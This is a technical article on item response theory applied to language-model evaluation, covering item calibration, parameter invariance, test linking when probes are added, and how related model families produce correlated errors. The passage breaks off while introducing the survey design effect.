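# Item parameter invariance and test linking when probes are added to AI evaluation batteries

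## Items, models and latent traits

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for test results. Testers use it to describe each question by a few numbers, such as its difficulty, and each test taker by a level on a latent trait. The trait is an ability or disposition that can't be observed directly, so testers infer it from the answers. Psychometricians, the statisticians of educational and psychological testing, laid the foundations in the 1960s for human exams. Researchers now apply the same theory to language models.

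Suppose an evaluation team has given a battery, a set of test items scored together, to about a hundred language models. Some months later, the strongest models pass nearly every item, or a new kind of misbehaviour appears, and the team adds new probes (items that test behaviour). The team then has to determine whether models that took the original battery can be ranked with models that took the longer one, and whether the new probes measure the same trait as the old items. A model's average pass rate cannot answer either question, because it depends on the mix of items.

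### The response matrix

The data form a table with one row per language model and one column per item. A cell holds 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues built such tables for six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). Their table for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 77 rows and 400 columns.

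The tester decides what counts as a pass. On HarmBench, a pass is a safe response. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to bioweapons, the same researchers coded a correct answer as unsafe, so a model passes by getting the question wrong.

The average of a row is the model's pass rate, which gives every column the same weight. Two models that pass 300 of 400 items get the same score, even if one failed the 100 hardest items and the other failed 100 easy ones. Some columns don't help tell models apart, because every model passed or every model failed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) began with 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and had 5,067 left after removing such columns and the items without answers.

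### The logistic models

In IRT each item has a curve, the item response function, which gives the chance of passing at every level of the trait θ. The common curves are S-shaped and come from the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), which many authors call the Rasch model, is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(θ) is the chance that a language model with trait level θ passes the item, exp is the exponential function, and b is the item's difficulty. Trait and difficulty lie on one scale, and a model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds the discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance rises around b:

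P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The slope of this curve at b is a/4. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c, the chance of passing for a model with hardly any of the trait, for instance by picking among the options of a multiple-choice question:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The item in the table has b = 0.5, a = 1.5 (1 in the 1PL column) and, for the 3PL, c = 0.25. For a model at θ = −1, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25, so the 2PL probability is 1/(1 + e^2.25) ≈ 1/10.49 ≈ 0.10. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

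| Trait level θ | 1PL | 2PL | 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The floor, c, makes the most difference for weak models, and its meaning is open to dispute. Partchev (2004) objects in *A visual guide to item response theory* that guessing is something test takers do, some more than others, and hardly a property of an item. Fitted values of c tend to fall below the rate of blind chance, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the name "pseudo-chance level".

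Most recent work on language models uses the 2PL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that choice on eight benchmarks. They ruled out equal discriminations on every one, and discrimination varied about tenfold within each. Adding a floor improved the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, on only one benchmark, and no model richer than the 2PL did better on the Bayesian criterion for any benchmark. The language models they tested wrote free-text responses, so the result may not carry over to multiple-choice batteries.

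When two items differ in discrimination under the 2PL, their curves cross, so the steeper item can be harder for weak models and easier for strong ones. The items then have no single order of difficulty that holds for all models.

### Information and the standard error

An item helps to locate a model on the trait only if its outcome is in some doubt. Fisher information expresses this as a number. For a 2PL item it is

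I(θ) = a² P(θ) (1 − P(θ))

Without guessing, an item's information peaks at θ = b, where it equals a²/4. For the example item, information is 0.56 at θ = 0.5 and 0.19 at θ = 2 or θ = −1. A guessing floor of 0.25 lowers it to 0.34 at θ = 0.5 and 0.04 at θ = −1.

A battery's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of a trait estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum. Twenty items like the example give information of 11.25 at θ = 0.5, so the standard error is 0.30. At θ = 2 they give 3.9, and the standard error rises to 0.51. To reach 0.30 at θ = 2, the team would need 58 such items, or a smaller number with difficulties near 2. This is the usual reason for adding hard items when models improve.

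Every item with nonzero discrimination adds to the sum in the formula, so adding items shrinks the computed standard error whatever the new items measure. A smaller standard error is therefore not evidence that the old and new items measure the same trait.

Estimates of θ can be widely spread and still imprecise. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models had pass rates above 0.95, but the estimates for those models ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with pass rates of 0.957 and 0.999 had estimates nearly five units apart. The first failed 43 dialogues and the second failed one, so their order is believable. But nearly every item is far too easy for the top model, so the test information at its θ is close to zero, and a single mistake by the judge that grades the responses could move its estimate a long way.

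### Calibrating items and scoring models

Calibration estimates item parameters from the response matrix of a cohort, the language models whose answers are used in the fit. Scoring estimates one model's θ using item parameters that are already known. Both use the same formulas, but scoring is much easier.

The likelihood of a candidate θ is the product of P(θ) for each item the model passed and 1 − P(θ) for each item it failed. The model's score is the θ that makes this product largest, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. Under the 1PL, the estimate depends only on the number of passes. Under the 2PL, it also depends on which items the model passed. Partchev shows that it is the θ at which the expected passes, each weighted by its item's a, add up to the observed passes weighted the same way. A model that passes every item has no finite estimate, because the product keeps growing with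 θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the product by a standard normal prior, a bell curve centred on zero, and using the θ at which the result peaks.

In calibration, the trait levels are unknown too. A common method is to treat them as draws from a population, average over that population, and choose the item parameters that make the whole matrix of responses most probable. How well this works with a few hundred models is a separate question.

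The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every θ and every b changes no probability, and neither does doubling every θ and every b while halving every a. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving the trait a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory*, a statistical review. A θ of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the calibration cohort. Calibrating the same items on a stronger cohort shifts all the numbers, even though the items and models are the same.

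### Item response theory in language-model evaluation

The first calibrations for language technology used people's answers. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, took 180 sentence pairs from a test of textual entailment, which is judging whether one sentence follows from another. They split the pairs into two sets of 90 and collected answers to each set from about 1,000 crowd workers. They kept the 124 pairs that fit item response theory, then scored a neural network on the scale built from the human answers.

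Public leaderboards later supplied enough results to calibrate items on language models. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used these results to shorten benchmarks. They ran a new model on 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They then estimated the model's traits with the item parameters held fixed, and used the curves to predict its results on the remaining questions. The predicted accuracy was within about 2% of the true accuracy on average.

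*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) proposes Fluid Benchmarking, a method that selects items for each model instead of using a fixed test. After each answer, it recomputes θ and selects the unused item with the most information at that θ, so stronger models get harder items. The researchers calibrated six benchmarks on 102 pretrained models, excluding fine-tuned and merged versions because clusters of near-copies could skew the fit. They tested the method on checkpoints, the saved intermediate states of six other models in training.

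With 100 random items and plain accuracy, a checkpoint's predicted rank on a second benchmark of the same capability was off by 16.9 places on average. Scoring the random items by θ cut this error to 10.6 places, and choosing items adaptively cut it further to 8.7, so most of the improvement in prediction came from the trait scale. The jitter of the training curves fell only from 19.8 with accuracy to 17.8 with θ on random items, but adaptive choice reduced it to 6.1, so most of that reduction came from the choice of items. With 500 random items, θ was slightly more jittery than accuracy.

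Adaptive selection also reduced the number of mislabelled questions. Sessions of 100 randomly chosen MMLU items contained about 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 under Fluid Benchmarking, which rarely selects such items because they tend to have low discriminations.

Hofmann and colleagues note that items no model in the cohort passed all get the same maximum difficulty. This limit matters for growing batteries because a new model stronger than the whole cohort soon reaches those items, and the old calibration cannot rank them by difficulty. The paper therefore recommends updating the calibration regularly with new results.

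In 2026, researchers began applying the method to safety batteries, where the trait is a disposition, such as how strictly a model refuses requests. Spagliardi and colleagues extended Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted 2PL models to eight, using responses from up to 192 language models.

### Three assumptions

All of these uses rest on the same assumptions, and an added item can break any of them.

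The chance of passing an item rises with the trait. Lalor and colleagues removed a sentence pair about a man on stilts because its observed curve did not keep rising. In a safety battery, the direction of this relationship needs particular care, since a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

An item response model can have more than one dimension, as long as the number is stated. With one dimension, a single trait θ must account for everything the answers have in common. With several, the term a(θ − b) becomes d + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ and so on, where each item has one discrimination per trait and d sets its general easiness. Hofmann and colleagues found a case where one dimension was too few. The language model Amber-6.7B's performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, declines during training. When they fitted one trait to all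 six benchmarks together, Amber's estimated ability rose because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that moved with the general trend, which hid the decline. They went back to fitting one trait per benchmark.

Local independence is the assumption that answers to different items are independent given the trait θ. Across a mixed cohort, answers to two items may correlate strongly because strong models pass both and weak models fail both. Among models with the same θ, the correlation should vanish. Five questions about one passage are likely to violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage can fail all five. Scoring multiplies the probabilities of the individual answers, so it then counts one misreading five times and makes the standard error too small. New probes that paraphrase old ones cause the same problem.

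### Comparing scores from different item sets

A pass rate depends on both the model and the items it is given. Chen and colleagues describe total scores as suitable when everyone answers the same items, and less useful or even unusable when they do not. Trait estimates are meant to be comparable even when the items differ, because the calculation accounts for item difficulty.

Suppose a model passes 82 of 100 items that follow the 1PL, all with b = −1. The θ that gives a 0.82 chance of passing is −1 + ln(0.82/0.18), or 0.52. A team then adds 100 harder items with b = 1, and the model passes 38. From the new items alone, θ is 1 + ln(0.38/0.62), or 0.51. The overall pass rate drops from 82% to 60%, but the trait estimate from all 200 items is still 0.51, and its standard error falls from 0.26 to 0.16.

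The agreement holds by construction, because both sets of difficulties are on one scale and both sets of items measure one trait. On a real battery, both conditions need evidence.

Lalor and colleagues offer early evidence on whether a model's trait estimate (θ) stays similar across item sets of different difficulty. On the pairs labelled as contradictions, their neural network scored 87.9% on the easier set and 78.9% on the harder one, with θ estimates of 1.54 and 1.78. On the neutral pairs, it scored 88% and 83%, with θ estimates of 0.42 and 0.44. The estimates are closer than one would expect from the accuracies, at least for the neutral pairs. But this is only one network, and the accuracies cover more items than the trait estimates do. The two sets were also calibrated separately on different groups of crowd workers, so comparing the estimates assumes that the groups were equally able.

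In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) doubt that IRT can provide such comparability at all. They agree that an aggregate score depends on the benchmark as much as on the system, but object that the parameters IRT extracts depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks were used in the fit. If a different cohort had put the new items at 0.6 instead of 1, with the old ones still at −1, the 38 passes would give a θ of 0.11, and the old estimate would no longer appear stable. The comparison therefore depends on parameter invariance, the property that an item's parameters are the same in every population when expressed on a common scale.

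## What parameter invariance means

Parameter invariance means that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination whichever language models a team calibrates it on, and that a model has the same trait level whichever items it answers. A team that adds probes to a battery relies on the first property when it keeps the old item parameters for newer models, and on the second when it compares models that answered only the old items with models that answered the longer set.

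Pass rates are not invariant. If an item has a = 1 and b = 0, models at θ = −1 pass it 27% of the time and models at θ = 1 pass it 73% of the time, so a team would call the item hard if its cohort were weak and easy if its cohort were strong. Both percentages lie on the same curve, P(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Either team could recover the whole curve from its own cohort, provided that the cohort's models differ in θ, because two points are enough to determine a and b.

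Invariance applies to the true parameter values, and estimates of them still vary by chance. Suppose a model's estimated θ is 0.9 on the old items (standard error 0.3) and 0.2 on the new ones (standard error 0.4). The standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The gap of 0.7 is therefore 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the model's true θ differs between the two sets of items.

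### Scale indeterminacy

Even perfect invariance does not make the numbers from two calibrations equal. Replace every θ by Aθ + B, every b by Ab + B and every a by a/A, where A is any positive number and B is any number at all. The term inside the logistic function becomes

(a/A) × [(Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)] = a(θ − b)

A and B cancel, so the probability of every answer is unchanged and no amount of data can distinguish the two sets of parameter values. Any guessing floor c also stays the same. In the 1PL, where every a is 1, A must also be 1, so only the shift B is free.

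Suppose a team calibrates three items on a cohort whose θ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A year later, it calibrates them again on a stronger, less varied cohort, which would have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 on the old scale. The software again sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the new trait values are 2θ − 2, with A = 2 and B = −2.

| Item | Old a | Old b | New a | New b |
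|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

No item has changed, although someone who compared the columns directly would conclude that items 1 and 2 had become easier, that item 3 had stayed the same and that all three had lost half their discrimination. The ratios between discriminations are the same in both calibrations, and so are the ratios between gaps in difficulty. The gap from item 2 to item 3, for example, is three times the gap from item 1 to item 2 on either scale. If invariance holds, the new difficulties plotted against the old ones fall on a straight line, apart from estimation error. An item well off the line is evidence against invariance.

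With the 1PL, the gaps between item difficulties should agree across groups. *ROAR-CAT* (Ma, Richie-Halford and colleagues, 2025) used a 1PL with a fixed guessing floor to calibrate a reading test separately on four groups, mostly schoolchildren, who had to decide whether strings of letters were real words. Every item gets a higher difficulty when it is calibrated on a weaker group, but the made-up word "hust" was harder than "ggnoi" by 3.55 to 3.81 units in all four groups.

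Setting the mean to zero in each cohort does not put the cohorts on a common scale. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why the answers alone cannot establish a common scale. If one group passes more items, the analyst can assign that group a higher mean trait, or can keep the means equal and make every item easier for that group. Both descriptions fit the data equally well. The same problem arises within a single project when analysts split a large benchmark into parts and calibrate each part separately. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the results as provisional difficulty scales that analysts still have to align. Aligning them requires values for the linking constants, A and B.

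### Meredith's definition

The psychologist William Meredith gave the usual formal definition in a presidential address to the Psychometric Society, published as *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993). Let X be the answers, W the latent trait or traits that they measure, and V any variable that someone might use to pick out a subpopulation, such as age or sex. The answers are measurement invariant with respect to V if

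F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all values of x, w and v, where F is the distribution function. Wu, Li and Zumbo put it in words: the probability of a score given the true score and the group is the same as its probability given the true score alone. For language models, V might be the developer or the release date. Once a team knows a model's θ, learning that the model came out in 2026 should not change the predicted chance that it passes an item.

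Meredith proved that this condition is equivalent to independence between X and V among test takers with the same trait level. Every subpopulation selected on V therefore has the same response curves, whatever the selection rule. Meredith's result generalizes the psychometrician Frederic Lord's 1980 definition of an unbiased item as one with the same curve in every group. When the condition fails for an item, that item has differential item functioning (DIF). *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, by Thissen, traces the same idea in factor analysis back to the 1930s.

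Whether a test is invariant always depends on the choice of V. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not when the analyst also divides each sex by age. Similarly, invariance between open-weight and closed models would not guarantee invariance between models released two years apart.

The theorem also covers only selection on V, not selection on the answers themselves. If a team keeps only the models that passed at least 80% of the battery, it favors those that were lucky for their trait level. The remaining models then pass items more often than their θ predicts, even if every item is invariant. The same bias arises when a team draws its cohort from the top of a leaderboard that uses the same items.

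In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to language models. They regard invariance as necessary for comparing people and language models on a personality test, and they extend the question to comparisons between models, since evaluators now use the same benchmarks for thousands of them.

### The argument for invariance

The case for carrying item parameters from one population to another rests on three premises:

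- The response function is correct. In each population, the chance of passing follows the curve that the analyst fits.
- The same trait operates in both populations. Two models with the same θ have the same chance of passing, whichever population they belong to.
- The scale is fixed, so that a given value of θ means the same level in both.

Under the 2PL, the first premise means that the item has parameters a₁ and b₁ in one population and a₂ and b₂ in the other. The other premises imply that a₁(θ − b₁) = a₂(θ − b₂) at every trait level found in both populations. Each side is a line in θ, and two lines that agree at two points are the same line, so a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂.

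The derivation is sound, but each premise is an empirical claim about the models and items at hand. André Rupp's dissertation, *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, treats the idea that a measurement model guarantees invariance as a myth. Fitting a 2PL to two cohorts always yields two sets of parameters, and the analyst has to check whether they agree after allowing for A, B and chance.

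Fitting the wrong response function can by itself make an item's parameter estimates disagree between cohorts. Suppose a multiple-choice item follows a 3PL with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, but the analyst fits a 2PL, which has no floor. Weak models at θ = −2 and −1 pass 27% and 32% of the time, and the 2PL curve through those two points has a = 0.26 and b = 1.85. Strong models at θ = 1 and 2 pass 76% and 93% of the time, and the curve through those points has a = 1.41 and b = 0.19. The item, trait and scale are the same for both cohorts, but the estimated difficulties differ by more than one and a half units because each cohort covers only part of the true curve and the analyst extends that part with the wrong formula.

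The premise of a common trait fails when passing an item also depends on something else. Suppose the chance of passing depends on θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ + d, where θ₁ is the trait the team wants to measure and θ₂ is familiarity with the answer format. If all recent models are one unit higher on θ₂ than all older ones, the item's difficulty on the θ₁ scale is 0.5 lower for the recent models. Meredith suspected that item bias usually comes from a latent variable like θ₂, which is irrelevant to what the test's makers meant to measure. Items that depend on format to the same degree would all shift together, and the analyst could mistake the shift for a general gain in θ₁.

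The argument also requires the two populations to overlap in trait level. If the weakest recent model is stronger than the strongest old one, there are no old and recent models with equal θ to compare. The team then has to trust the fitted curve outside the range of its data.

### Specific objectivity

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch wanted something stronger than equal parameters. He tells the history in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977). In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs asked for a study of 125 people, then about 20 years old, who had needed extra help with reading at school. Records showed their results on a series of reading tests, but the texts had become harder as the pupils improved. Rasch therefore had to follow a trait over time through changing tests, much as an evaluator must when a battery grows.

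Rasch proposed that the expected number of misread words is the product of a pupil's reading weakness and the text's difficulty. Among pupils with the same total number of errors on two texts, the split of errors between the texts then depends only on the ratio of the two difficulties, because the pupil's parameter cancels out. Rasch saw the importance of this only in 1959, when the economist Ragnar Frisch was astonished by the cancellation.

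The same thing happens with pass-or-fail items under the 1PL. Among models that pass exactly one of two items, the probability that they passed item 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(b₁ − b₂))

If an AI model passes exactly one of two items, the probability under the Rasch model that it passed item 1 depends only on the item difficulties, b₁ and b₂, and not on the AI model's trait level, θ. If b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, that probability is 73% in both weak and strong cohorts. An analyst can therefore estimate the difference in difficulty by counting how many of these AI models passed each item, without knowing or assuming anything about how the trait is distributed. Rasch called such comparisons specifically objective, meaning that comparing two items involves no other items and no person parameters, and comparing two people involves no other people and no item parameters. Without this property, he wrote, the result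 of comparing two people depends on who else took the test, as if the heights of books on a shelf could affect a comparison between the volumes of a glass and a bottle.

Unequal discriminations prevent the cancellation. Let item 1 have a = 1 and b = 0, and item 2 have a = 2 and b = 1. Among models that pass exactly one item, the odds that it is item 1 are exp(2 − θ). The probability is 88% at θ = 0, 50% at θ = 2, and 27% at θ = 3. The counts therefore depend on the cohort, so the analyst has to estimate the trait levels or assume a distribution for them. The total score is also no longer enough to estimate θ. Followers of Rasch see these as reasons to build a test from items with equal discriminations and to drop items that do not fit the model.

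Researchers who fit richer models answer that items often differ in discrimination, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found on every safety benchmark they analysed. Imposing a common value on such data makes the response function wrong, which undermines invariance. Removing the misfitting items would restore the cancellation of the trait parameter, but it would also change what the battery covers. The cancellation makes estimation much easier, but invariance does not require it, since the parameters of a 2PL are also invariant if the 2PL is correct. A Rasch-type model that replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve fits most data about equally well, yet its trait parameter does not cancel. It would be odd if one of two nearly identical curves allowed invariant comparisons and the other did not. Rupp likewise concludes that no single one-trait model is best under all the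 conditions he examined.

The choice of response model affects the item difficulties estimated from language models' answers. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted a 2PL and a Rasch model to the same MMLU answers from 1,000 open-weight models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.894. Weakly discriminating items probably explain part of the difference. When such an item's pass rate is far from 50%, the 2PL gives it an extreme difficulty, because its nearly flat curve reaches 50% only at an ability far from the average.

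Wright, an advocate of the Rasch model, developed and distributed software for it at the University of Chicago. He recommended checking invariance by dividing test takers by total score, estimating each item's difficulty separately in each group, and seeing whether the estimates agree. This check is demanding because the groups differ in the trait by design.

The Rasch model and the ordinary 2PL both assume a single dimension. Harvey Goldstein, a British statistician, objected to this assumption. His criticism goes back to *Consequences of Using the Rasch Model for Educational Assessment* (1979), and in 2012 he was still complaining that the Rasch literature is "insistent that only a single dimension is needed in any given application". In his view, analysts assume one dimension at the start rather than discovering it in the data. Linacre and Fisher quote this passage in *Harvey Goldstein's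 Objections to Rasch Measurement* and reply that the number of dimensions depends on the application. Linacre adds that anyone who speaks of "more" or "less" of something has already treated it as a dimension.

That reply explains why a tester would want a single dimension, but it does not show that the answers to a particular battery have one. Goldstein's objection still holds on this point, and it is stronger for a battery that grows, because even good evidence for one dimension in the old items does not show whether probes written later will fit it.

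### Evidence from language models

Comparing item difficulties between cohorts is a weak test of invariance when the cohorts share most of their models. *RIDE* (2025), a project on harder variants of mathematics problems, calibrated 2,000 items on 35 language models and then again with two weaker models added. Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties was 0.9968. But 35 of the 37 models in the second fit were also in the first, so the order of difficulties could hardly have changed much. The result shows that the fit is stable when these two models are added, but it is little evidence that a different cohort would give the same difficulties.

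Paquin and Jain divided their 1,000 models at random into two cohorts of 500 and fitted a 2PL to each. The MMLU difficulties from the two cohorts correlated at 0.992. This is evidence that the estimates are precise, since with 500 models they depend little on which models happen to be in the cohort. It is weak evidence of invariance, because random halves come from the same population. If the 2PL is wrong for MMLU, or if the questions measure a mixture of traits, the estimates from both halves contain the same error and still agree. Closely related models can also fall on both sides of the split, which makes agreement more likely.

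They then compared an early cohort of 99 models, from the Pythia, Falcon and Llama-2 families, with a recent cohort of 606, including Llama-3, Qwen2 and Gemma models. The correlation fell to 0.832. Estimation error limited the correlation to at most 0.967, so most of the drop needs another explanation. The greater strength of the recent models does not explain it, because a change in the mean or spread of θ changes only A and B, which do not affect the correlation.

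Ma and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using data from people. They obtained their attainable values by shuffling participants among groups of the original sizes and recalibrating.

| Groups compared | Observed correlation | Attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test: research volunteers (306) and wealthier public schools (315) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Reading test: research volunteers (306) and schools for language-based learning disabilities (109) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
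| Reading test: research volunteers (306) and poorer public schools (1,230) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| MMLU: early models (99) and recent models (606) | 0.832 | 0.967 |

The schools for learning disabilities have the lowest correlation with the volunteers, but much of the shortfall comes from the small sample of 109. The poorer public schools have a slightly higher correlation but a larger departure from invariance. Their pupils were older, with a median age of 15 against 10, and they answered faster, so they may have approached the task differently. The gap between the early and recent language models is a little larger than the gap between these schools and the volunteers.

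The MMLU result is evidence against the three premises taken together, but it does not show which one failed. Recent models may have met some of the questions in training, which would make those items easier for them at a given θ. The response function could also be wrong. MMLU is multiple-choice and the 2PL has no guessing floor, so if many of the early models answered near chance, the difficulties estimated from them would be distorted as in the 3PL example. Paquin and Jain's main finding is that features of a question's text predict difficulty differently in science and non-science subjects, but they say this does not prove that θ is incomparable across models.

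A high correlation can hide real changes. Difficulties in the full MMLU calibration have a standard deviation of 2.24. If one item in ten became one unit harder, regardless of its original difficulty, the correlation between the true old and new values would still be 0.991. For an item with a = 1, that change would lower a 50% chance of passing to 27%. Rupp shows more generally that correlation coefficients can miss differences between groups, so a team should also check how far individual items lie from the line.

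How much this matters for a model's score depends on the direction of the changes. Dividing 0.832 by 0.967 gives 0.86, an estimate of what the correlation would be without estimation error. With a standard deviation of 2.24, that leaves a scatter of about 1.1 units around the line that relates early to recent difficulties, which is a large error for a single item. But if the errors are unrelated and the items discriminate equally well, they shift a θ estimated from 100 items by only about 1.1/√100, or 0.11. Rupp found that a lack of invariance had little practical effect in many conditions. Errors in the same direction do not average out. If all the old items had become half a unit easier for recent models at a given θ, every recent model's θ would be half a unit too high, and the correlation would be the same.

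## Language models as a small and related population

Where invariance fails, an item's estimated difficulty is a kind of average over the cohort. An item that is one unit harder for Llama models than for all others will have a higher estimated difficulty in a cohort made up mostly of Llama models than in a mixed one. A reported difficulty therefore refers to some population of language models, even if nobody has specified which.

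### The population behind a calibration

Nobody keeps a register of language models from which to draw a random sample. A school survey can use a register of pupils, so that each pupil has a known chance of selection and the results refer to everyone on the register. Calibrations with language models often use whatever models a public leaderboard lists, and many of those derive from one another. Developers fine-tune an existing model by training it further, merge several models by combining their weights, or distil a model by training another to imitate its answers. Each derived model adds a row to the response matrix, as does each later version of the original.

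Paquin and Jain describe their MMLU cohort as a leaderboard rather than a designed sample. Its 1,000 models include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size, and 319 of the models are Llamas. Developers also sometimes choose among variants before making a model public. Yang and Chen (2026) recount in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best.

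Copies also shift any scale that the analyst sets by the cohort's mean and standard deviation. If 100 models have a mean θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding 100 copies of a model at θ = 2 raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.22. A model at θ = 0 then moves to −0.82 on the new scale.

If a team only wants to describe the models it has already tested, the cohort is the whole population. If the team plans to score next year's models with the old item parameters, it has to treat the cohort as a sample from a wider, hypothetical population. NIST, the US standards institute, draws the same distinction for items in its 2026 guidance AI 800-3, which separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions.

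In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fit family effects to data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They define a family as a working grouping of models with similar architecture, training data and pre-training. They say the families are not a probability sample from a finite list of all possible families, and they treat the family effects as random in the sense of a superpopulation, an imagined source that could have produced other families too.

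The standard errors from such a fit measure uncertainty under the fitted model, so they don't cover the possibility that next year's developers will use methods that aren't reflected in any of today's families. Cai and colleagues' proof for their estimates also assumes that the number of families grows while the number of models in each stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to a leaderboard that grows only by adding fine-tunes of Llama.

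### Similar trait levels and shared errors

Related models tend to have similar trait levels. This is not a problem by itself, because an IRT model predicts each answer from θ, and twenty related models near θ = 1 still provide twenty observations of the item's curve near that point. Estimating the rest of the curve requires models at other trait levels. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also lists clustered trait levels, which can cause problems for some estimators, among the features that distinguish AI data from human testing data.

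Related models can also share errors, so that they fail an item together while other models at the same θ pass it. This violates the assumption that, given the trait levels, one test taker's answer carries no information about another's. Jin and Jeon (2025) pair this assumption with the local independence of items in *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence*.

Suppose an item has a = 1 and b = 0, and 20 sibling models at θ = 1 each have a 73% chance of passing it. If their answers are independent, the number of passes averages 14.6 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the family's pass rate estimates the curve at that point fairly well. If all 20 inherit the same answer from their base model, they all pass or all fail. The average over many such items is still 14.6, but the standard deviation rises to 8.9, and the family provides only as much information about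 the curve as a single model would.

### How strongly errors correlate

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

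When models choose the same wrong option, it suggests a common cause, but a pass-or-fail matrix does not record which wrong option each model chose. For calibration, the dependence that matters is that models tend to fail the same items more often than θ and the item parameters predict.

Yang and Chen come closer to measuring this, because they correlated passes and failures across items. For 12 families on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the median correlation between siblings was 0.707, and near-clones reached 0.985. Models from different providers correlated at 0.500. In a broader set of 45 families on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the median was 0.746. Yang and Chen attribute these correlations to item difficulty, which affects all language models, and to a family component. Difficulty is already in the item parameters, so only the family component breaks independence. Taking difficulty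 out leaves siblings with a correlation of

(0.707 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.41

Part of that still reflects similarity in trait level, since two models of unequal strength fail different numbers of items. Pairs from different providers with matched accuracy correlate at 0.601, and using them as the baseline gives a result of 0.27. The 0.27 figure is the better guide to shared errors at a given θ, although it comes from a few hand-picked families and averages over all items.

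A high correlation between unrelated models is harder to interpret. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the models' joint failure, but measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. A sentence pair that people find clear and most language models get wrong is easy by that measure, but calibrating on language models would give it a high difficulty parameter (*b*). Difficulty estimated this way may therefore explain much of the 0.39 correlation. An error shared by all of today's models would raise the item's estimated difficulty, and the estimate would stay high until a differently trained family passed the item easily.

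In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found much less dependence among 24 models. Ali looked for questions that the models got right or wrong together beyond what overall skill explains, and counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct however the options were ordered. A marginal excess remained, which Ali traced to two pairs of near-duplicates and one unusual small model. In a cohort with few close relatives, independence given θ may be a fair approximation.

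### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they sample whole villages or schools. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* explains that the textbook formulas for sampling error don't apply to such designs. The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

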